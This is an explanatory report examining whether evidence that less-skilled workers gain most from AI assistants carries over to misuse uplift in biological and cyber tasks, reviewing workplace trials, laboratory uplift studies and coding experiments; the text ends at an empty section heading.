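# Do AI's larger productivity gains for less-skilled workers show who gains most from AI in misuse?

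## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help some people more than others. Economists have studied these differences mainly at work, by giving an AI assistant to some employees but not others and comparing what the two groups produce. Researchers in biosecurity and cybersecurity have asked how much the same systems would help someone who wanted to make a weapon or break into a network. They want to measure misuse uplift, which is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with having only the internet and other public tools.

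In many workplace experiments with AI, the less-skilled workers gained most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer support agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The assistant made no difference to how many problems agents with more than a year's experience solved per hour. This report asks whether the same pattern holds for misuse. If it does, AI may help untrained attackers most, and governments and AI companies might need to worry mainly about people who could not have carried out an attack without it.

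The answer matters because far more people lack training in, say, virology than have it, so a tool that made even a small fraction of the untrained capable would add many possible attackers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this conclusion from a trial on biology questions, saying that more and more people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. There are few experts, but they start closer to success, so a little help may be enough for one of them to succeed where a beginner given much more help would still fail. The answer also matters for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which AI developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's commitment, as reported in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), concerns help to novices who want to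 create biological threats, while Anthropic's concerns help to individuals and doesn't mention how much they already know.

### Misuse uplift as a comparison

If a chatbot correctly explains a dangerous procedure, but its user could have found the same explanation with a search engine in ten minutes, the uplift is only the ten minutes saved. This is why the definition starts from what a person could do with public tools. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that safety testing often skips this comparison. In red-teaming, testers try to coax harmful material out of a model. They tend to stop once the material appears, and their reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with ordinary web search.

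Vaccaro and colleagues propose to express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, and a ratio of 5 means it made the user five times better. If the user could not do the task without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. They keep that case and treat it as a warning flag, since the model has made an incapable person capable.

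Whether beginners or experts gain more from AI can depend on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or a difference. In an invented example, a beginner succeeds at a task 1 time in 100 without AI and 4 times in 100 with it, while a specialist goes from 40 in 100 to 60. The beginner has the larger relative gain (the ratio), 4 compared with 1.5. The specialist has the larger absolute gain (the difference), 20 percentage points compared with 3. A claim about who "gains most" is therefore unclear unless the measure is specified.

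The most reliable way to measure either kind of gain is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to have AI or not, so that the groups differ only in their access to it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one with 153 people over eight weeks of laboratory work. The control group had the internet, with firewalls blocking every known AI tool, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other group had the same internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course in using such models before being assigned to a group. Some of the workplace evidence doesn't come from randomised trials. The customer support firm gave out its assistant in stages, as training slots allowed, and the economists had to correct for that statistically.

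An "internet only" control group is one choice among several. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance or were running them. The interviewees described some control groups that had only basic search and others that could consult human experts or use other software. The measured uplift from the same model can rise or fall with that choice. Choosing well is also getting harder, because so many everyday tools now include AI that researchers usually have to block it deliberately to create a group without it.

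### Two senses of "uplift"

"Uplift" also has a wider meaning. Paskov and colleagues apply "human uplift study" to any trial, or near-trial, of how AI access changes human performance, and their interviewees worked on education and labour as well as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Of the 16 studies they discussed, seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer, since some of these studies find that AI does not improve performance.

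*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and Anthropic also uses it mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the change in a model's own scores from one version to the next. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, cite a definition that specifies the comparison (existing tools such as internet search) but not the task, so it also covers harmless tasks. RAND has since used the word in the narrower setting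 of harmful tasks, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe as a human uplift study.

From here on, this report uses "uplift" only in the misuse sense and "gains" for improvements at ordinary work. A reader who sees "AI uplifts novices" in a paper on office work and again in a paper on pathogens can easily assume that the first confirms the second, but whether it does is the question of this report.

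### Novices and experts

A novice has little or no training in the task at hand, and an expert has advanced training or long practice in it. Each study sets its own cutoff, and the lower-skilled group may not be new to the work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, for example, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) measured how 758 people at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group performed on a preliminary task before randomly assigning AI. The less-skilled participants are those who did worse on that task.

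| Study | Whom it treats as less skilled | What these people already had |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support agents new to the job, some with under a month in it; separately, agents with low performance scores | A paid job answering questions about business software |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consultants below the average on a preliminary task | A post at a firm that admits around 1% of applicants |
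| Hong and colleagues | Adults with at most two weeks' hands-on practice in the relevant laboratory techniques | For about four in five, undergraduate status; for half, a background in the biological sciences |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments | For 47 of the 57, a scientific or technical background and some Python programming |

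The people called "novices" in a workplace study and in a laboratory trial may have very little else in common. Almost anyone outside Boston Consulting Group would call its below-average consultants experts. The new support agents, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues call novices in the abstract of their 2023 working paper, were closer to true beginners, but their employer had hired them for the job and managers coached them weekly. The laboratory volunteers had no coach, because the trial was designed without human guidance to imitate a person learning alone.

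Being a novice at using AI is different from being a novice in the field. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might well succeed after six months of learning the tool. By contrast, some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had no training in biology but had experience testing language models and writing prompts for them. A trial that mixes the two kinds of inexperience, or reports only one, leaves it unclear which drove the result.

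Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for these studies, so they use students, professionals and other stand-ins, whose motives and patience differ from those of someone intent on harm. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a basic limit on how far the results apply to real attackers.

### Skill gradients and levelling

The skill gradient is the way the gain from AI rises or falls with the user's skill. A levelling effect is a narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers when both use AI. Writers often treat the two as the same, but a gradient that favours weaker users does not always produce levelling. In the invented example above, the beginner's relative gain is much larger than the specialist's, so the relative gradient favours the beginner. But the gap between them grows from 39 points to 56, so there is no levelling.

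Finding a gradient takes four measurements: novices with and without AI, and experts with and without AI. The gradient is the difference between the novices' gain from AI and the experts' gain, which statisticians call an interaction effect. Trials on hazardous tasks often include only some of these measurements. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, had experts answer some of the same questions as the novices, without AI and with 15 to 30 minutes for each. The data can show whether a novice with AI beats an expert without it, which matters for deciding whether AI can stand in for training. The data can't show what the same experts would have scored with AI, so they can't show whether experts would have gained more or less than the novices did.

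### The inference in four premises

The step from the help desk to the attacker looks like one thought, but it contains four claims, and each can be tested without the others:

1. In ordinary work, less-skilled people really do gain more from AI than skilled people.
2. The cause of this difference is known.
3. The same cause operates in hazardous work.
4. A larger gain means a larger risk.

If all four premises hold, AI adds most to the danger from untrained people. The following sections examine the premises in this order. If one fails, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, because trials on hazardous tasks could independently find larger gains for less-skilled people.

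Contrary to the first premise, skilled people gained more in some experiments, and AI slowed them down in others. The premise also has a possible statistical problem, because people who score badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to score better the next time with or without AI.

The argument needs the second premise because a pattern found in one kind of work does not by itself show that the same pattern will hold in another. The developers of the support assistant gave extra weight in training to top performers' conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed those workers' habits on to everyone else and had little to offer the top performers. If that is the cause, the pattern should recur wherever a model has learned good practice and beginners can apply it by copying, but not in work where copying is of little use.

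Hazardous work could easily be of that kind. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that findings from benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones. An office worker mostly knows what a good result looks like, while an attacker's methods are often obscure, and the attacker tries to break systems that the office worker uses as intended. Office studies also report the average gain of typical users, whereas the worry about misuse is the worst case, a determined person using the tool as well as it can be used. Vaccaro and colleagues do not test their view, so it is a reason to look at trials on hazardous tasks rather than evidence about their results. Laboratory work adds a further doubt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from what it calls real uplift, a gain in what an unskilled person can do in an actual laboratory.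 Such work draws on tacit knowledge, know-how gained by practice or from a teacher that is hard to put into words. A support agent can paste in a suggested reply, but a laboratory novice needs manual skill to carry out a suggested step.

The fourth premise sounds obviously true, so it is the most likely of the four to go unexamined. The hypothetical beginner's chance of success quadrupled but is still only 4 in 100. Whether a thousand such beginners are more dangerous than ten specialists who now succeed 60 times in 100 depends on how many of each would try and on whether a partial success does any harm. Productivity experiments don't measure either of these.

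## Experiments in which less-skilled workers gained most

Researchers have found larger gains from AI for less-skilled workers in customer support, professional writing, management consulting, software development and general office work. These studies are the main support for the first premise. They differed in how they measured skill and in whether the gains were in speed, quality or both.

### Customer support

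Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat, in sessions of about 40 minutes. Their AI assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 further trained on customer support chats. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

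The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose who got it first. Agents who later received it were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the AI's effect. The economists instead compared each agent with their own earlier record, and allowed for growing experience and for changes that affected everyone. This lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%, or 0.3 more problems resolved an hour. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. However, the economists had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared its AI users with all the other agents who lacked the assistant.

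To measure skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents against their colleagues on speed, share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the ranks over three months. With the assistant, agents in the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while those in the highest fifth showed no significant change. The gain also varied with experience. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, and this gain shrank steadily until it vanished after a year in the job. The 2023 working paper gave slightly different figures, with a gain of 14% on average and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers, compared with 30% for less-skilled and less-experienced agents in the later version.

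The share of problems the best agents resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Over the following months, the top agents still followed its suggestions more often, and this increase was as fast as among weaker agents.

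The economists used technical failures to see whether agents had learned anything from the assistant. During these outages, which lasted minutes or hours, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than before they had it. The improvement was slight for agents who had used the assistant for a month and clearer for those who had used it for three. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, though, so the estimates are noisy, and the customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems. The economists could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether they solved the customer's problem, so the faster chats are weak evidence of learning.

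A randomised experiment in the same occupation found that the gains favoured less-skilled workers even more strongly. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. It diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of each chat. On average, chats became only about 1% shorter, ratings rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem just as often.

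Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings and found large differences behind the small average effect. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest fifth, 0.19 for the next and 0.08 for the middle one, and didn't change significantly for the fourth. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days rose by about one percentage point. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the best agents handled several chats at once. As some evidence for this, these agents spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant, but the study didn't test the explanation directly. Luck in the earlier ratings may also exaggerate the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top.

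The gap at Taobao thus narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. Wherever a study reports a levelling effect, estimating how much AI adds to a weak attacker requires the weak group's own gain, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap between weak and strong.

### Writing and consulting

The support agents had an assistant designed for their job, but in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested an ordinary chatbot, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled their work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, Noy and Zhang asked a random half to sign up for ChatGPT and told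 them they could use it on the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for a tool. Three professionals from the same occupation then graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

People without access to ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Those with access took 11 minutes (40%) less, and their grades were 18% higher. Between 10 and 20% of the control group seem to have used ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect of using it is probably somewhat larger.

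The measure of skill here is the grade on the first task, which everyone wrote without AI. Participants with low first grades gained one to two points on the second task and saved about 10 minutes. Those with high first grades saved about the same time, but their grades did not change. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and only 0.14 among people with access to ChatGPT, so earlier performance predicted later performance much less well in the ChatGPT group.

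One reason is that many participants handed in what ChatGPT wrote. A third reported submitting its first answer unedited. About half reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and more editing didn't lead to better grades. Noy and Zhang also had evaluators grade raw ChatGPT answers, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw answers did. Grades should converge when people submit much the same text. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT wrote better press releases than the weaker professionals, but little evidence that those professionals became better at writing them.

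The 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues were a more select group. The researchers gave some of them the April 2023 version of GPT-4, some the same model with a short course on writing prompts, and the rest no AI. About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

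Consultants who used AI completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. Those without AI had an average quality score of 4.4. GPT-4 alone raised this score by 30%, and GPT-4 with the course raised it by 34%. Three design specialists later regraded the answers and found somewhat larger effects.

Both halves of the group improved, but the weaker half improved more. The published article shows this comparison in a chart without giving percentages. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) puts the gains at about 43% for consultants who scored in the bottom half on the preliminary task and 17% for those in the top half. These are relative gains, but the bottom half almost certainly gained more points too. To gain as many points, the top half would have needed starting scores two and a half times as high as the bottom half's,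 and without AI most consultants scored within half a point of the average on the main task.

The chart compares the AI users' scores on the shoe task with their own scores on the preliminary task, which was about drinks. It has no bars for consultants who did both tasks without AI, so some of the difference between the two halves could come from the change of task, or from people who did badly on the first task by chance and then improved. This doesn't affect the average gains, which compare consultants with and without AI.

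### The business case on which AI users did worse

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other 373 consultants a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with company insiders, and asked them to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers chose this business case because GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material.

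| Group | Correct recommendations | Time compared with no AI | Rating for coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the short course | 60% | 30% less | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The course seems to have lowered their accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups is only marginally significant. It had taught them how to get more out of GPT-4, which was little help on this task.

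The ratings in the last column came from graders who did not know the right answer, and they preferred the AI users' recommendations even when those were wrong. In effect, GPT-4 had made the errors harder to see. Consultants who had solved the preliminary case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one, with or without AI, so ability still made some difference. But many consultants accepted a wrong answer even though they were working in their own field, had bonuses at stake, and did not have to use the tool.

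The experiment shows that the same people, using the same model, could gain a lot on one task and lose on another that looked about equally hard. It can't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the second task was a single case that the researchers picked for its difficulty. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary the "jagged technological frontier". They expect it to move, and a case that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 may be easy for a current model. Consultants could still make the same mistake on any task that the current model gets wrong.

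### Coding

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues pooled three randomised trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company had run on their own developers. In each trial, a random subset of the developers got GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. The researchers could follow some developers for up to 14 months, according to their 2024 slides, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. Neither the writing nor the consulting experiment observed people in their real jobs over a long period.

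Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with gains from roughly 6% to 46%. The individual trials were noisy and their results differed between companies, so the pooled figure is firm evidence of some gain but only an imprecise estimate of its size.

MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, reports that less-experienced developers in the trials gained more and were also more likely to take up the tool. The two findings are hard to separate, because junior developers who use an assistant more often will gain more from having it even if each use helps them no more than it helps a senior colleague. Use also differed at Taobao, where agents in the lowest fifth used the assistant in 39% of their chats and agents in the highest fifth in 18%. Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of actual use as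 well as the effect of access, and the weakest agents still gained most. The distinction between access and use has some importance for misuse, because a person determined to do harm will presumably use whatever tool they have.

This average is uncertain, and any difference between junior and senior developers is even more so. Like the other studies, the coding trials found larger gains for less-skilled workers, but they add little evidence of how much larger those gains are.

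### People with different levels of schooling

Employers choose their staff, so the workers in a firm tend to resemble one another. Cruces and colleagues avoided this by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, from survey panels. They compared people who had completed more than half of a degree beyond high school with people who had completed less than half or had only a high school diploma. Education measures skill less closely than an earlier score on similar work does, but it isn't affected by luck on a single attempt.

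Participants received an email from a manager with a short report attached. From the text, a graph and a table, they had to diagnose what was going wrong in a business such as a cafeteria, and reply with the diagnosis and a solution. A random half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same screen, with the report already loaded. The experiment took place in late 2025 and is the most recent of these studies.

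Cruces and colleagues report scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, here among less-educated participants without AI. AI raised the scores of less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more-educated participants by 0.83. This cut the more-educated group's lead by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Less-educated people with AI did much better than more-educated people without it. AI did not narrow the gap in speed, as it saved the more-educated group about a minute and a half and the less-educated group about a minute.

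Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, graded every answer using a marking scheme. Because an AI grader might favour AI prose, Cruces and colleagues had two economics students mark a tenth of the answers as well. The correlations between the students' marks and the model's were above 0.9.

After the task, everyone answered questions about it without the assistant. Less-educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less-educated participants who had not, but 0.20 lower than more-educated participants who had used it. The task and the questions were different tests, so the gains can't be compared exactly, but a gain of 1.24 with the assistant and 0.17 just afterwards suggests that most of the improvement depended on having the tool. These participants had only about 10 minutes to learn from the assistant, while the support agents had months of daily use.

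### What the tasks have in common

Nearly all of this work was short and written, and someone could judge it soon after the worker finished.

| Work | Model | Time without AI | How the result was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software support | GPT-3 with further training, 2020–21 | About 40 minutes a chat | Problems resolved, customer surveys |
| Shopping support | Qwen, early 2024 | About 8 minutes a chat | Customer ratings, repeat contacts |
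| Professional writing | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | 27 minutes | Grades from people in the same occupation |
| Consulting, new shoe | GPT-4, 2023 | 84 minutes for 17 of the 18 tasks | Grades from business students |
| Consulting, business case | GPT-4, 2023 | 38 minutes | One correct answer |
| Coding | GitHub Copilot | Ordinary work over months | Count of completed tasks |
| Reply to a manager | GPT-4.1, late 2025 | About 11 minutes | Marking scheme |

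The models had also been trained on a lot of similar material. Press releases, polite emails and computer code are all plentiful online, and the two support assistants were trained on their own industry's conversations. The effect was visible at the software company. The assistant there shortened chats by about 10% for the most common questions, such as those on payroll, and by 14% for moderately rare ones, which agents seldom handled but which appeared often enough in the model's training data. It shortened chats about the rarest questions by 11%, and made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic.

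Noy and Zhang chose tasks that required no inside knowledge or precise facts, which they say probably made ChatGPT look more useful than it would be in a real job. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT in their own jobs said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked information about their particular customers or products.

Mistakes on most of these tasks also did little harm and were easy to spot. A support agent who sends a bad suggestion hears from the customer within minutes, and a manager can quickly see whether a press release reads well. The business case was the exception, because wrong answers written with AI read better than right answers written without it, and a reader would have had to go back to the interviews to notice the problem.

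All of these models, including the GPT-4.1 used in the Argentine experiment, have long been superseded. The sizes of the gains are specific to those older models, and how the gains vary with skill may also differ with newer ones. A better model could further shrink the differences between users if people mostly hand in its output, as they did in the writing experiment, or widen them if getting the most from it takes judgement that only some users have. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can move in one direction and then reverse as AI improves.

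## Experiments in which skilled workers gained more, or AI slowed them down

In an experiment with small business owners in Kenya, AI helped the stronger ones and harmed the weaker ones. Unlike someone answering a support chat or writing a press release, an owner has to decide what to work on and may wait weeks to find out whether the decision was a good one. Stronger participants also gained more from AI in a student debating competition. Much of the other evidence that skilled users gain more is less direct, and one often-cited paper shouldn't count as evidence.

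### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The entrepreneurs ran fast-food joints, poultry farms, internet shops and other small firms, and most made a profit of about $15 to $340 a month. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

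A randomly chosen group got free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and explained the benefits of each and how to carry it out. The researchers had given it background on Kenyan small businesses, so that someone trying to raise money would hear about family loans and savings groups rather than venture capital. The control group received business training guides, mainly so that both groups received something, since people who get help may report better results out of politeness. The guides had almost no effect on what people did, and only one of the 640 participants mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

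Over the next two months, both groups reported their revenue and profits in four surveys. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Otis and colleagues had also planned in advance to compare entrepreneurs whose firms had been performing above the median with those whose firms had been below it. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations larger for the stronger half. They performed just over 15% better than similar entrepreneurs in the control group, while the weaker half performed about 8% worse.

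*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports a gap of just over 0.20 standard deviations. The weaker half did nearly 10% worse, and the stronger half "may have benefited" by over 15%. That wording suggests that the harm to the weaker half is the firmer result.

To explain the gap, Otis and colleagues analysed the WhatsApp conversations and the entrepreneurs' descriptions of what they had changed. Weak and strong entrepreneurs asked similar questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to act on some of them. They differed in which suggestions they chose from the nearly two dozen that the average user received. The weaker ones tended to pick generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers'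 article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that these moves often reduced profit margins. Stronger entrepreneurs chose more specific changes. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another started selling a new car wash detergent that customers wanted.

The gap comes from a randomised comparison, but this explanation rests on an exploratory reading of texts. In a draft dated February 2024, Otis and colleagues instead wrote that the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they sought help with harder problems. Skill was also measured indirectly, by how well the business was doing, which depends on location, capital and luck as well as on the owner's judgement. A more profitable firm may simply have had the money to try a tailored idea.

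### Student debates

In the Kenyan experiment the user had to choose among suggestions, and in a debate the user also has to perform. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports a randomised trial in a university debating competition. It lasted three days and involved 142 undergraduates in law, economics and business, according to *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*, an article from Esade, the Spanish university where Roldán-Monés works. His plan for the trial, *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates* (2023), was to give one group a short training in ChatGPT and let them use it through three rounds of one-to-one debates, while the other group prepared with ordinary internet access.

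One of the questions in the plan was whether ChatGPT would reduce inequality in debating skill. Roldán-Monés found that it increased inequality, because high-ability students benefited significantly more than low-ability ones. *Management Science* published the paper in November 2026.

ChatGPT could supply arguments, but students still had to pick the ones that would work, say them well and respond to an opponent's unpredictable replies. In the writing experiment, participants could hand in the chatbot's text unedited, and many did. The debating trial resembles a misuse trial in that its control group had the internet. It was small, though, and its participants were students, not professional debaters or negotiators.

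### Patent drafting

Experienced workers can also learn more from using AI. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a three-month trial by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers, with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Independent attorneys scored the lawyers' drafts without knowing who had an AI drafting assistant. Access to the assistant raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90 days.

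The lawyers' later judgement without the assistant also improved, but mainly among the experienced ones. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage, so the results on learning come from a small group, and the subgroups by experience are even smaller. Autor has called AI a "skill-disequalizer" for young workers and warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*).

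The support agents who worked faster during outages had also retained something they learned from their assistant, and their work was mostly routine. Patent drafting requires more judgement, which may be why beginners learned less from watching AI do it. Someone who needs AI only once doesn't have to learn from it, but someone working on a long project might need to, especially if the tool becomes unavailable or refuses to help.

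### Programmers in their own projects

The best-known trial among experts came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well. Chance decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, sets out how far the result was from what people expected:

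| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the tasks | 20% less |
| 34 experts in economics | 39% less |
| 54 experts in machine learning | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the trial is good evidence that these developers were slower with AI but gives only a rough estimate of how much slower. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to the time they spent checking, debugging and fitting in AI-written code. He contrasts this trial with one in which freelance developers all wrote the same small web server and finished 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. That task was self-contained, and less-experienced developers gained more.

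The METR trial doesn't show a skill gradient, because everyone in it was experienced. Showing one would also require measuring newcomers to the same projects with and without AI. Newcomers might have gained a lot from AI, or lost even more time than the experts did. The trial does show that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, even just after finishing the work, so surveys in which users estimate their own gains are weak evidence for any pattern by skill.

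The first experiment ran from February to June 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second one with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

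METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because the developers most enthusiastic about AI avoided the experiment. Many would not do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task took. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

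Saving time is only one kind of gain. Some developers in the second experiment said that AI changed which tasks they took on, or how thoroughly they tested and documented their code. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR therefore asked about the value of AI-assisted work separately from its speed.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem of developers holding back tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave all participants eight hours to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model, and randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus users achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total gain from AI. But if newer models can save this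 much time over older ones, the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools.

### Coding agents and what their users know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that sessions with knowledgeable users succeeded more often, even though an AI agent can read a project's files, write code and run it with little supervision. The study covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

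A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating reflects expertise in the task, not the person's job, so an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

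Other classifiers judged whether the session had achieved its goal. They labeled a success "verified" only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or finished code that the user had saved to the project. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved similar work of similar value by people in similar occupations.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated more skilled |
|---|---|---|
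| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Failed with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. Experts also got more work out of each instruction, with a typical prompt leading Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. A background in coding mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

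These success rates don't measure gains from AI, because everyone in the data used it. Suppose that without Claude, novices would have succeeded 2% of the time and experts 25% (both invented figures). If experts succeed 33% of the time with Claude, it would have added 13 percentage points for novices and 8 for experts. Novices would then have gained more, although they still succeeded less often. Under other assumptions, experts would have gained more. Anthropic writes that a person without expertise "will get far less from the same tool", but its data can only show that such a person succeeds less often.

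The expertise ratings are also weak because they came from the same transcripts as the verdicts on success, and a session that goes badly can make its user look less competent. For instance, a person's rating falls when Claude has to keep correcting them, though the project may be failing for other reasons. This could account for part of the gap, and Anthropic's comparison of similar tasks doesn't remove the problem.

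### Skill in using AI

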